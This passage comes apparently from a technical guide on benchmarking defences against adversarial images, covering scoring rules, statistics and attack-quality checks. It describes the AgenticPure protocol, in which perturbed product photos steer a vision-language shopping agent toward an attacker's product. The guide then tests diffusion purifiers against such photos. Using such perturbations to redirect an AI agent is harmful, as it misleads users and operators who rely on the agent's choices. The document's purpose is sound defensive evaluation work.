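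The gap can be larger when the attacks use different norms to measure perturbation size. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Compared with accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. A benchmark should report a per-image score for each norm before combining the scores, because many robustness claims cover only one norm.

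Adding an attack can lower the per-image score of a deterministic defence but never raise it, so scores from banks with different numbers of attacks aren't comparable. Even a large bank can miss attacks that combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation can reduce accuracy more than choosing the more effective of the two for each image.

### Which images should count?

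Dong and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by the number of all test images, but divide the success rate of an untargeted attack by the number that the model classified correctly before the attack. The two figures therefore don't add up to 100%, and they can rank defences differently. Here is an invented example with 100 images, where the attacks never turn a wrong answer into a right one:

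| Defence | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 60 | 60% | 35 of 95 (37%) |
| Y | 80 | 56 | 56% | 24 of 80 (30%) |

X classifies more attacked images correctly, but Y has the lower attack success rate because the calculation excludes the 20 images that Y misclassifies even without an attack. Robust accuracy over all the images is the safer main score, since a defence can't improve it by misclassifying clean images.

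Another option is to keep only the images that the base model classifies correctly. Lin and colleagues did this in their held-out test, which used 273 of 300 shop pages. Every defence is then tested on the same images, but the score doesn't reflect whether a defence corrects the base model's mistakes. Keeping only the attacks that fooled the base model, as DEEPSEC did, causes the more serious problems described earlier.

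### Defences that can reject an input

If a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, a detector that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that rules this out. The defence must classify the clean image correctly, and must either reject every perturbed version or classify it correctly. For an attack bank, with ⊥ standing for a rejection, this becomes

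$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{reject}}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[D(x_i)=y_i\big]\ \min_{k}\ \mathbf{1}\big[D(x_i^{(k)}) \in \{y_i, \bot\}\big]$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the version of image $x_i$ altered by attack $k$. A detector that rejects everything now scores zero.

This score still counts a rejection the same as a correct answer, which is wrong for a car that has to obey a stop sign. A results table should therefore list separately the shares of attacked images that the defence classified correctly, rejected and misclassified. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold. The designer should fix one threshold before the final test and use it for every attack.

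Tramèr also proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given a perturbed image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The clean image is one such image, so the search can succeed. Anything it finds is within ε of the clean image, so a robust detector must label it correctly. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the proof provides a plausibility check on a detector's claimed robustness.

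For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply that a classifier with 90% at 4/255 exists, when the best known classifier had about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The theorem concerns every perturbation within the budget, so a detector can score 90% on a bank without contradicting it. But the designer can't claim 90% robustness from that score without also implying that a classifier much more robust than any known one exists.

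### Defences with random answers

For a randomised purifier, the 0 or 1 in the grid becomes a probability $p_{ik}$, which the tester estimates by running each stored image many times.

The tester should estimate the probability of a correct answer under each attack, and then take the lowest. Suppose a defence gives a wrong answer on 10% of runs whatever the attack. If the tester runs each of eight attacked versions of an image once and counts the image as correct only when all eight answers are right, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the images count as correct, although the attacks had no effect. Choosing the lowest estimate also favours unlucky runs, so the tester should score the chosen attack again on new runs.

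In Lin and colleagues' results, the Divide-and-Conquer purifier's accuracy was 87.5% against all eight perturbations in the bank, but 85.0%, the figure given earlier, against only the three built to survive web-image processing. Randomness probably explains the higher score against all eight, because adding five attacks can't raise the per-page worst case for a deterministic defence.

However, 43% is the right figure for an attacker who gets eight tries and needs only one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker and is often unnecessary for robustness. A benchmark should specify how many tries the attacker gets.

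Some systems purify an input several times and combine the results, and the rule for combining them is part of the defence. Lin and colleagues tested a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer on questions about text in photographs. Clean accuracy fell by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four runs, but by 4.0 points when they took the most common answer from 20 runs. They chose each defence's rule by its accuracy on clean development inputs, so the attacks couldn't influence the choice.

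### One budget or a curve?

Dong and colleagues argue that accuracy at a single perturbation budget is not enough to compare defences. They tested 16 models against 15 attacks and plotted how accuracy changed with the budget. They also plotted it against the number of attack steps or queries, because a defence that fails after 10 steps is weaker than one that fails after 100, even if both end at 0% accuracy.

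Their results for two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, PGD training and TRADES, show why the curve matters. PGD training was more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% against 84.9%. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but PGD training was more accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both were trained for a budget of 8/255, so the result at 0.15 is little guide to their performance in intended use, but an operator who expects larger perturbations might choose differently.

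Dong and colleagues also ran transfer tests, in which the choice of source model matters as much as the budget. The table gives accuracy under BIM (PGD without the random start) at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean (%) | White-box attack (%) | Transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 3.2 | 58.9 |

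The transferred attacks came from the TRADES model, except those on TRADES itself, which came from the PGD-trained model. The transferred attacks did so little damage that the undefended network scored as well as the PGD-trained one. TRADES's 2-point lead is also hard to interpret, because it was tested on different adversarial images.

To draw a curve from an attack bank, the organisers need to store attacks at several budgets. At each budget, they should count an image as lost if any stored attack of that size or smaller fools the defended model. The curve then can't rise as the budget grows if the defence is deterministic. The smallest perturbations that fool the source model are a poor substitute, because they only just cross its decision boundary and often fail to transfer.

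The area under the curve would give a single number for each defence. But Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it isn't a fair comparison between models whose clean accuracy differs.

### Comparing defences at equal clean cost

Comparing a well-tuned purifier with JPEG compression at one arbitrary quality setting can make the purifier look better than it is. Matching the defences' clean accuracy, as Ge and colleagues did, prevents this.

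Lin and colleagues use a more explicit rule. They measure how much a purifier lowers the score on clean inputs, try a range of settings for each simple transformation, and choose the setting with the largest drop that doesn't exceed the purifier's. The four-step Divide-and-Conquer lowered the clean score on shop pages by 3.0 points, and the matching settings were JPEG at quality 60, images reduced to 3 bits per colour value, and random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Against the web-resistant perturbations, the best of the three scored 40.0%, compared with the purifier's 85.0%. JPEG at quality 10 scored 68.3%, but it lowered the clean score by 7.5 points.

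Matching can also test one component of a defence. A purifier called SSNI estimates how much noise each input needs. It scored 56.7% on the full bank, while a purifier with a fixed noise level and the same clean accuracy scored 75.0%. The estimates therefore made the defence worse on these attacks.

Matching defences by their loss of clean accuracy is only as reliable as the measurement of that loss. Lin and colleagues used 200 clean pages, so each page changes accuracy by half a point, and the 95% interval for the purifier's loss ran from −0.3 to 6.5 points. JPEG appeared to lose 3.5 points at quality 90 and 3.0 at quality 60, which is probably chance because quality 90 changes the image less. Errors of this size could change the result of a close comparison, but not one with a 45-point gap. When the defences have many settings, plotting robust accuracy against the loss of clean accuracy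 avoids relying on one match.

### How uncertain is a score?

If a defence classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen images correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.0 points for 1,000 images and 12.4 points for 60. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, so it gives a perfect score on 60 images a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Lin and colleagues use for attack success rates, gives a more sensible range of 94% to 100%. Attacking each image in eight ways doesn't multiply the sample size by eight, because versions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together.

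A shared bank allows a more precise comparison than two separate margins do. Suppose defence X classifies 620 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and defence Y 590. If each had faced its own random set of images, the difference would be 3.0 points with a margin of 4.3. On the same images, the margin depends on how often the two disagree:

| Pattern of errors (invented) | Both right | Only X right | Only Y right | Both wrong | Difference, in points |
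|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same images | 570 | 50 | 20 | 360 | 3.0 ± 1.6 |
| Mostly different images | 370 | 250 | 220 | 160 | 3.0 ± 4.2 |

McNemar's test uses only the images on which the defences disagree. If only X is right on $b$ images and only Y is right on $c$, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 12.9 for the upper row and 1.9 for the lower row. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this test to compare safety filters on the same 1,445 prompts.

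The paired bootstrap also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. The tester draws a new sample of images from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference between the defences on that sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Lin and colleagues used this method to compare Divide-and-Conquer with and without the component that decides where to add more noise. The interval for each version's clean accuracy was about 8 points wide, but the interval for the difference was 3 points wide, from −1.75 to 1.25.

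Both methods need the result for every image, so a benchmark should publish the full grid of results. It should also correct for the number of comparisons. Twenty defences make 190 pairs, and if all were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction, which Lin and colleagues apply to their held-out tests, makes the significance threshold stricter.

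### Training runs and source models

These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Retraining an adversarially trained network from new random weights would also change its score. Suppose scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run and 1,000 images, the margin at 60% accuracy rises from 3.0 to about 5.0 points. Testing more images can't bring it below 3.9, but averaging five runs on the same 1,000 images would reduce it to about 3.5.

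A handful of runs may still be too few for a formal test. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on training methods for classifiers, compares methods over six paired runs. If two methods were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all six runs is 2 in 64, or 3.1%. Correcting for two comparisons doubles this to 6.3%, so even winning all six wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs, the uncorrected figure would be 0.2%.

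The choice of source model can add more uncertainty than either the images or the training runs, as the reversal between ViT-Base and EfficientNet-B7 showed. Resampling the images would not reveal this uncertainty, and an interval calculated from only a few source models would not be useful.

Lin and colleagues repeated their test on a second vision-language model and built a new bank for it. Divide-and-Conquer again beat the matched transformations, scoring 78.3% while they scored at most 28.3%. SSNI's score fell from 56.7% to 30.0%, so its robustness was much less stable than Divide-and-Conquer's lead.

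### Checking that the attacks work

A defence can also score well because the attacks are faulty. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) proposed six automatic checks for gradient attacks and used them to repair the tests of seven defences. After the repairs, the defences' accuracy fell from the reported 32–95% to 0–9%. In a gray-box test, most of the checks should be run on the source model, which the tester uses to build the attacks.

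| Check | What it would catch in a gray-box bank |
|---|---|
| Is the gradient zero or unavailable? | Perturbations that have no useful direction |
| Does the loss vary by 10% or more under tiny random changes? | Attacks that followed unreliable gradients and needed averaging |
| Did the attack find an adversarial example but return another image? | Harmless images stored in place of harmful ones |
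| Was the attack still improving in its last ten steps? | Attacks that needed more steps or a different step size |
| Does the attack fool the source but not the defended model? | Poor transfer, which may be due to the defence or to the choice of source |
| Does the attack fail even without a budget? | Attacks that got stuck or used an unsuitable loss |

The check for a lost adversarial example matters because PGD returned its last image, rather than its best one, in four widely used libraries. AutoAttack has a related problem, because it returns the original image if it fails on the source model. If this happens for 30% of a bank, a defence that scores 92% on clean images and 50% on attacked ones would appear to have a robust accuracy of 63%. A tester can catch this by counting the stored images that are identical to the originals.

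The transfer check works differently in a gray-box test, because it gives a warning whenever the defence succeeds. The warning still matters. For example, Pintor and colleagues tested a JPEG defence on attacks built without the compression step, and its accuracy was 74% under DeepFool and 51% and 70% under two versions of AutoAttack's PGD. An attack that accounted for the compression and aimed for confident errors cut accuracy to 1%.

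Even a sound attack method can perform badly in a particular piece of software. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For each model, they combined all the attacks into a best attack that uses the smallest successful perturbation found for each image. They then scored each implementation $a$ by

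$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}_{\text{best}}}$$

where $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and the areas lie under the curves of accuracy against budget. A score of 1 means that the implementation matches the best attack everywhere, and 0 means that it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. If the clean rectangle $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ has an area of 9, the best attack leaves 3 and another leaves 5, the other attack scores 4/6, or 0.67.

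The original code for AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, however, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 97%. An organiser should therefore compare at least two implementations before fixing the bank and record the software version and settings.

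*AttackBench* measures success on the model under attack, so a highly ranked attack may not transfer. To check transfer, the tester can run the bank of stored attacks on a second undefended model that wasn't used to build it, and on a defence that others have already broken. Random noise of the same size is also a useful comparison. If it lowers accuracy as much as the stored attacks do, the attacks are no more effective than noise. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) argues for active tests of this kind, in which the tester shows that an attack can succeed before counting its failure as evidence for a defence.

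## What does a complete gray-box benchmark look like?

AgenticPure, the protocol Lin and colleagues used in their tests on shopping agents, combines most of these precautions in one benchmark. It dates from November 2026 and compares purifiers placed in front of a vision-language agent. The inputs are more complicated than a classifier's, but most of the design would also work for image classification.

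### The agent, the purifiers and the attacker

The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. In the shopping task, it sees a 960-by-540-pixel page. A search box contains a product's name, and below it are five cards, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. The agent must give the number of the correct card. In the other task, which uses the TextVQA dataset, it answers a question about a photograph that contains writing.

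The five-card page follows a design from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), in which Seip and Hein altered a product photo by at most 8/255. This raised the average rate at which four open models chose that product from 20.7% to 83.7%. Seip and Hein didn't test diffusion purifiers, which they expected to be too slow for an agent that reads a new screen at every step.

Most of the purifiers in AgenticPure are versions of Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, designed for classifiers. With too little noise, a diffusion purifier leaves the perturbation in place, and with too much it destroys details that the model needs. DC therefore adds more noise in the regions to which the model pays most attention:

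$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x(t_l) + (1-M) \odot x(t_s), \qquad x(t) = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}(t)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x(t)$ is the image after adding noise up to level $t$, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}(t)$ falls as $t$ rises, so less of the original image remains. The mask $M$ is 1 in the regions with most attention and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The diffusion model first fills in the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the image as a guide, and then cleans the whole image. Lin and colleagues kept the original noise levels, 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside, and compared these purifiers:

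- DC-200 uses the original loop of 200 denoising steps, and DC-4 uses only four.
- DC-4+ is DC-4 with the noise level outside the mask raised to 0.3.
- DC-R is DC-4 on an input shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels.
- SSNI estimates how much noise each input needs.
- DiffCAP keeps adding noise until a stopping rule tells it that the image's features have settled.
- A plain diffusion purifier applies one fixed noise level everywhere.

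As before, the attacker knows the agent's model and task but not the defence. The budget is 64/255 for the photo of one wrong product on a shop page, and 8/255 for the whole photograph on TextVQA.

### The protocol in order

The diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrank every input to that size. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping tiles, purified each tile and blended the results. On TextVQA, where the answer may depend on small letters, DC-R lost 35.7 points of clean accuracy by shrinking the input, while DC-4 lost 4.0 points at full resolution. DC-4's answers came from a vote over 20 random runs and DC-R's from a vote over eight, which may explain a little of the difference. On shop pages, DC-R lost 16.5 points and DC-4 lost 3.0.

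A benchmark that changes how a defence runs can also break it by accident. To check their code, Lin and colleagues ran the purifiers without tiling on the data from the original papers. DC scored 69.5% on 256 clean images, with a 95% interval of 63.6% to 74.9%. The published score of 74.5% is just inside that interval. The check would catch a serious bug but could miss a small one. It covered only clean images for DC and SSNI, so it can't confirm that these two resist attacks as well as they did in the original papers.

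Lin and colleagues next built the attack bank on the undefended model, with eight perturbations for each shop page. Five are low-frequency, meaning they change colours smoothly over broad areas. The other three are web-hardened, meaning they were optimised under random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur so that they would survive a website's processing of uploaded photos.

Without a defence, at least one of the eight perturbations worked on 43 of 60 pages. Lin and colleagues then simulated a website that halves the photo's size, compresses it and enlarges it again. The low-frequency perturbations worked on only 2 pages, but the web-hardened ones worked on 31. A bank of only low-frequency perturbations would have made ordinary image processing appear to stop nearly every attack.

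They scored each defence on every page against the perturbation that hurt it most. They then matched JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random noise to each purifier's performance loss on clean pages, using the rule described earlier. Finally, they repeated the comparison on the held-out pages, whose products came from classes absent from the development pages.

### Results on the attack bank

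The table gives robust accuracy on shop pages, with 95% intervals. The web-hardened column covers only three of the eight perturbations, so its figures measure robustness more narrowly than those for the full bank.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Full bank, 60 pages (%) | Web-hardened only, 60 pages (%) | Full bank, 273 held-out pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 85.0 (76.7–92.5) | 83.2 (78.8–87.4) |
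| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 90.0 (82.5–96.7) | 88.3 (84.8–91.8) |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 83.3 (73.3–91.7) | 79.5 (74.4–84.2) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 (43.3–68.3) | 56.7 (43.3–68.3) | 57.1 (51.3–63.0) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0 (18.3–41.7) | 31.7 (20.0–43.3) | 39.2 (33.3–45.1) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 44.0 (38.1–49.8) |
| 3 bits per colour value | 3.0 | 36.7 (25.0–48.3) | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 39.2 (33.3–45.1) |
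| Random noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0 (19.2–40.8) | 33.8 (22.9–45.0) | 42.7 (37.3–48.2) |

On the full bank, DC-4 kept 87.5% accuracy, while the simple transformations matched to it kept at most 40.0%, which JPEG reached. On held-out pages, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%. JPEG's 40.0% is a modest improvement over no defence, since the undefended agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 development pages and so was right on at most 28.3% of them.

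The gap between DC-4 and the simple transformations narrowed when the shop processed the photos first. DC-4 then kept 90.8% and the best matched transformation 68.3%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the processing cut the gap from 50.0 points to 13.3 (3.3–23.3). An operator whose agent sees only compressed photos would therefore gain much less from the purifier than you would expect from the main figures.

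DC's mask also seems not to help here. Removing it lowered DC-4's robust accuracy by 3.3 points on the development pages (−1.7 to 9.2) and 1.6 points on the held-out pages (−0.7 to 4.0), so Lin and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from chance in either test. A plain purifier with one noise level scored nearly as well as DC-4.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Lin and colleagues also ran a defence-aware attack, which started from a perturbation in the bank and took 60 steps through the defence, averaging over two draws of the purifier's noise at each step. They used BPDA for JPEG. For each page, they counted the worst result among the stored perturbation and two new ones.

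| Defence | Pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence (%) | Attacker knows the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) |

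The order of the defences barely changed, unlike in the tests of purifiers for classifiers. But the bank greatly understated the difference between DC-4 and DC-4+, which were 1.7 points apart on the stored perturbations and 23.3 points apart against the informed attacker. DC-4+ differs only in adding more noise outside the mask, which lowers clean accuracy by another 2.3 points.

The purifiers' figures in the last column are still upper bounds, since a better attack might lower them. To check for this, Lin and colleagues ran the attack for 180 steps, with a restart, on 20 pages. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps hadn't been enough. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but that isn't very reassuring. Its accuracy in the main test was 57.5%, so the attacks in this check had hardly worked on it to begin with.

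In another check, they raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, enough to repaint much of the photo, and DC-4 still kept 30% accuracy. A stronger attack may lower that further, though even an ideal one might not reach 0%, because the correct product's photo remains untouched elsewhere on the page.

Robustness estimates for other diffusion purifiers have dropped as attacks improved. For example, DiffPure's dropped when Du and colleagues used exact gradients. When they also averaged 50 purification runs for each prediction, DiffPure's clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging probably removes some chance errors, but also some cases where an attack would have failed by chance.

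*TARO* (2026), a paper on another diffusion purifier, reports that a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy under a low-frequency attack called DiffBreak. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than the norm of the perturbation, so the result isn't directly comparable with DC-4's 57.5%. It does show how badly a purifier can fail against perturbations that resemble natural image content.

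### How the bank changed JPEG's score

The JPEG defence that lost accuracy to a better-prepared attack in the earlier example used a version of JPEG with usable gradients. Lin and colleagues also tested standard JPEG on the same 126 TextVQA photographs, with a budget of 8/255. Their original bank had a perturbation hardened against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. They then added one hardened against qualities from 10 to 95 (lower quality means heavier compression).

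| JPEG quality used as the defence | Original bank (%) | With the added perturbation (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 9.8 (5.0–15.1) |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 8.2 (4.0–13.2) |
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 0.8 (0.0–2.4) |

Adding any attack to a bank can lower a worst-case score, but the small drop at quality 50 suggests that the wider range caused most of the other two drops. The change cut quality 20's lead over quality 50 from 19 points to 10, so about half of that lead came from testing against attacks that weren't designed for quality 20.

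JPEG can remove a perturbation by rounding. It splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 20 and a pattern's strength is 43, JPEG stores 40. If an attacker raises the strength to 49, JPEG still stores 40, but at 51 it stores 60. Heavier compression uses larger steps, so it removes more of the changes made by an attack that wasn't designed for it. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the predicted share of changes removed and accuracy (0.19 on TextVQA), so rounding is only part of the explanation.

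The choice of attack mattered even more on shop pages. JPEG and blur kept 95.0% to 96.7% accuracy against Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the web-hardened perturbations at 64/255.

### What to keep and what to change

The best part of AgenticPure's design is its controls. Lin and colleagues compared DC-4 with an undefended agent, JPEG at the same loss of clean accuracy, DC without its mask and a plain purifier. The last three let them work out which part of the defence was responsible, whereas the undefended agent alone would have shown only that purification helps. When they blanked out the requested product's photo, the undefended agent was right on 21.0% of pages, about chance, so it was using the photos. Two people identified the products in altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones.

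The 60 attacked development pages are too few for close comparisons. The held-out pages largely solve this problem for the gray-box scores, but the defence-aware results come only from the development pages. DC-4's 57.5%, perhaps the most useful figure for an operator, therefore has an interval 25 points wide.

The bank also contains only attacks built on the undefended model. An attacker who suspects some kind of diffusion purifier, without knowing which, could build attacks on any public one. AgenticPure doesn't test against this kind of attacker, who knows more than its gray-box attacker and less than its defence-aware one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that attacks built on one defended system transfer to others in the same family, and one of its source models is a small diffusion purifier. The evidence is mixed, though, because TARO's purifier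 held up against DiffBreak examples built on a version of DiffPure. *PureProof*, an attack on vision-language models, is designed to survive diffusion purification without access to the target model.

Finally, AgenticPure tests single decisions, while a real shopping agent takes many steps. In Seip and Hein's tests, the agent's memory held its whole path from a blank browser to the shop. When they built attacks on the final page alone, success in the full task fell by 13 to 26 points. The mistakes a purifier causes on clean inputs could also add up over a task. If it caused an extra mistake on 3% of steps, and the mistakes were independent, about a quarter of ten-step tasks would go wrong.

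Speed also matters more in long tasks. DC-4 took 1.05 seconds per run on shop pages and used four runs per decision. DC-200 was about 43 times slower than DC-4 on those pages and scored almost the same. On TextVQA, 20 runs of 1.41 seconds each would take about 28 seconds if the system did them one after another.

### A specification for image classification

An image-classification benchmark can keep AgenticPure's controls and add many more images and source models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that it also needs varied attack methods. They built more than a hundred kinds of attack, most of them on an undefended ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the error rates for two of these attacks. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered copies of the image.

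| Attack | ResNet-50 itself (%) | DiffPure (%) | Adversarial training (%) | The 2017 competition's winning denoiser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 5.9 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.9 | 98.1 |

I-FGSM and OPS both fool their source model almost every time, so testing them on that model wouldn't show a difference between them. Yet DiffPure looks much better than adversarial training under I-FGSM and much worse under OPS.

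The following specification assumes that the organisers want to compare purifiers, input transformations and detectors, with adversarially trained networks as a second group.

1. State that the attacker knows the ordinary base models, their training data and the task, but not the defence, and can't send queries. "Gray-box" alone doesn't tell readers this.
2. Run every purifier, transformation and detector in front of the same ResNet-50 and the same vision transformer. A purifier's score can depend heavily on the model behind it, as SSNI's did.
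3. Test adversarially trained networks on the same images, but rank them in a separate table. They replace the base model, so their scores also reflect the choice of network.
4. Collect 10,000 new photographs and divide them as suggested earlier, with 3,500 for each of two final rounds. Neither side can then tune its settings on the final images.
5. Supply each image at the size that the classifier expects, and count any further resizing as part of the defence. Shrinking alone can cost more accuracy than the rest of a purifier.
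6. Use ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and report any test at 16/255 separately. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that heavy distortion can make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.
7. Build attacks on an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of both base models, and on a ResNet-50 behind a public purifier. Undefended sources alone can understate the damage several times over, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends sources both similar and dissimilar to the target.
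8. On each source, run PGD, OPS, a low-frequency attack and an attack hardened against image processing. A defence that stops one of these may fail against another.
9. Harden the last of these attacks against the heaviest compression, blur and noise that any defence in the benchmark uses. Otherwise, a defence can gain points just by using a stronger setting than the attacks expected.
10. Before freezing the bank, try it on another undefended classifier and on a defence that others have already broken, and compare it with random noise of the same size. A weak bank makes every defence look good.
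11. Include JPEG, reduced colour depth, random noise and a purifier with one fixed noise level, each matched to the clean cost of the defence under test. A complicated defence should beat a simple one that costs no more.
12. Have designers fix the number of random runs, the rule for combining them and any rejection threshold on the defence-tuning images, then score on fresh runs. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first random failure as a success overstates an attack.
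13. Make the main score the share of all images that survive every stored attack within the budget, and print clean accuracy beside it. Add a table with a row for each source and attack, because one number can hide a failure against a whole group of attacks.
14. Publish the result for every image, with paired intervals for the differences between defences. Readers can then check whether a small lead is more than chance.
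15. Run a defence-aware attack on 500 random images from the final round for every defence and simple transformation, and continue it until more steps stop helping. The bank alone would have missed the gap between DC-4 and DC-4+.
16. Report the seconds per image and the hardware. Two versions of a purifier can score the same when one is 43 times slower.
17. After the first round, publish its bank and build another from the remaining images, with at least one new attack method. Designers will tune their defences to whatever is public.

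With five sources, four attacks and two budgets, the bank has 40 altered versions of each image, or 140,000 altered images per round. DC-R took 0.29 seconds per run to purify a 256 by 256 image on an H100, a fast data-centre processor. At that speed, four runs on every altered image would take about 45 hours for each purifier, which is manageable. A purifier 43 times slower would need about 81 days, so the organisers should compare slow defences on the same random sample of the images.
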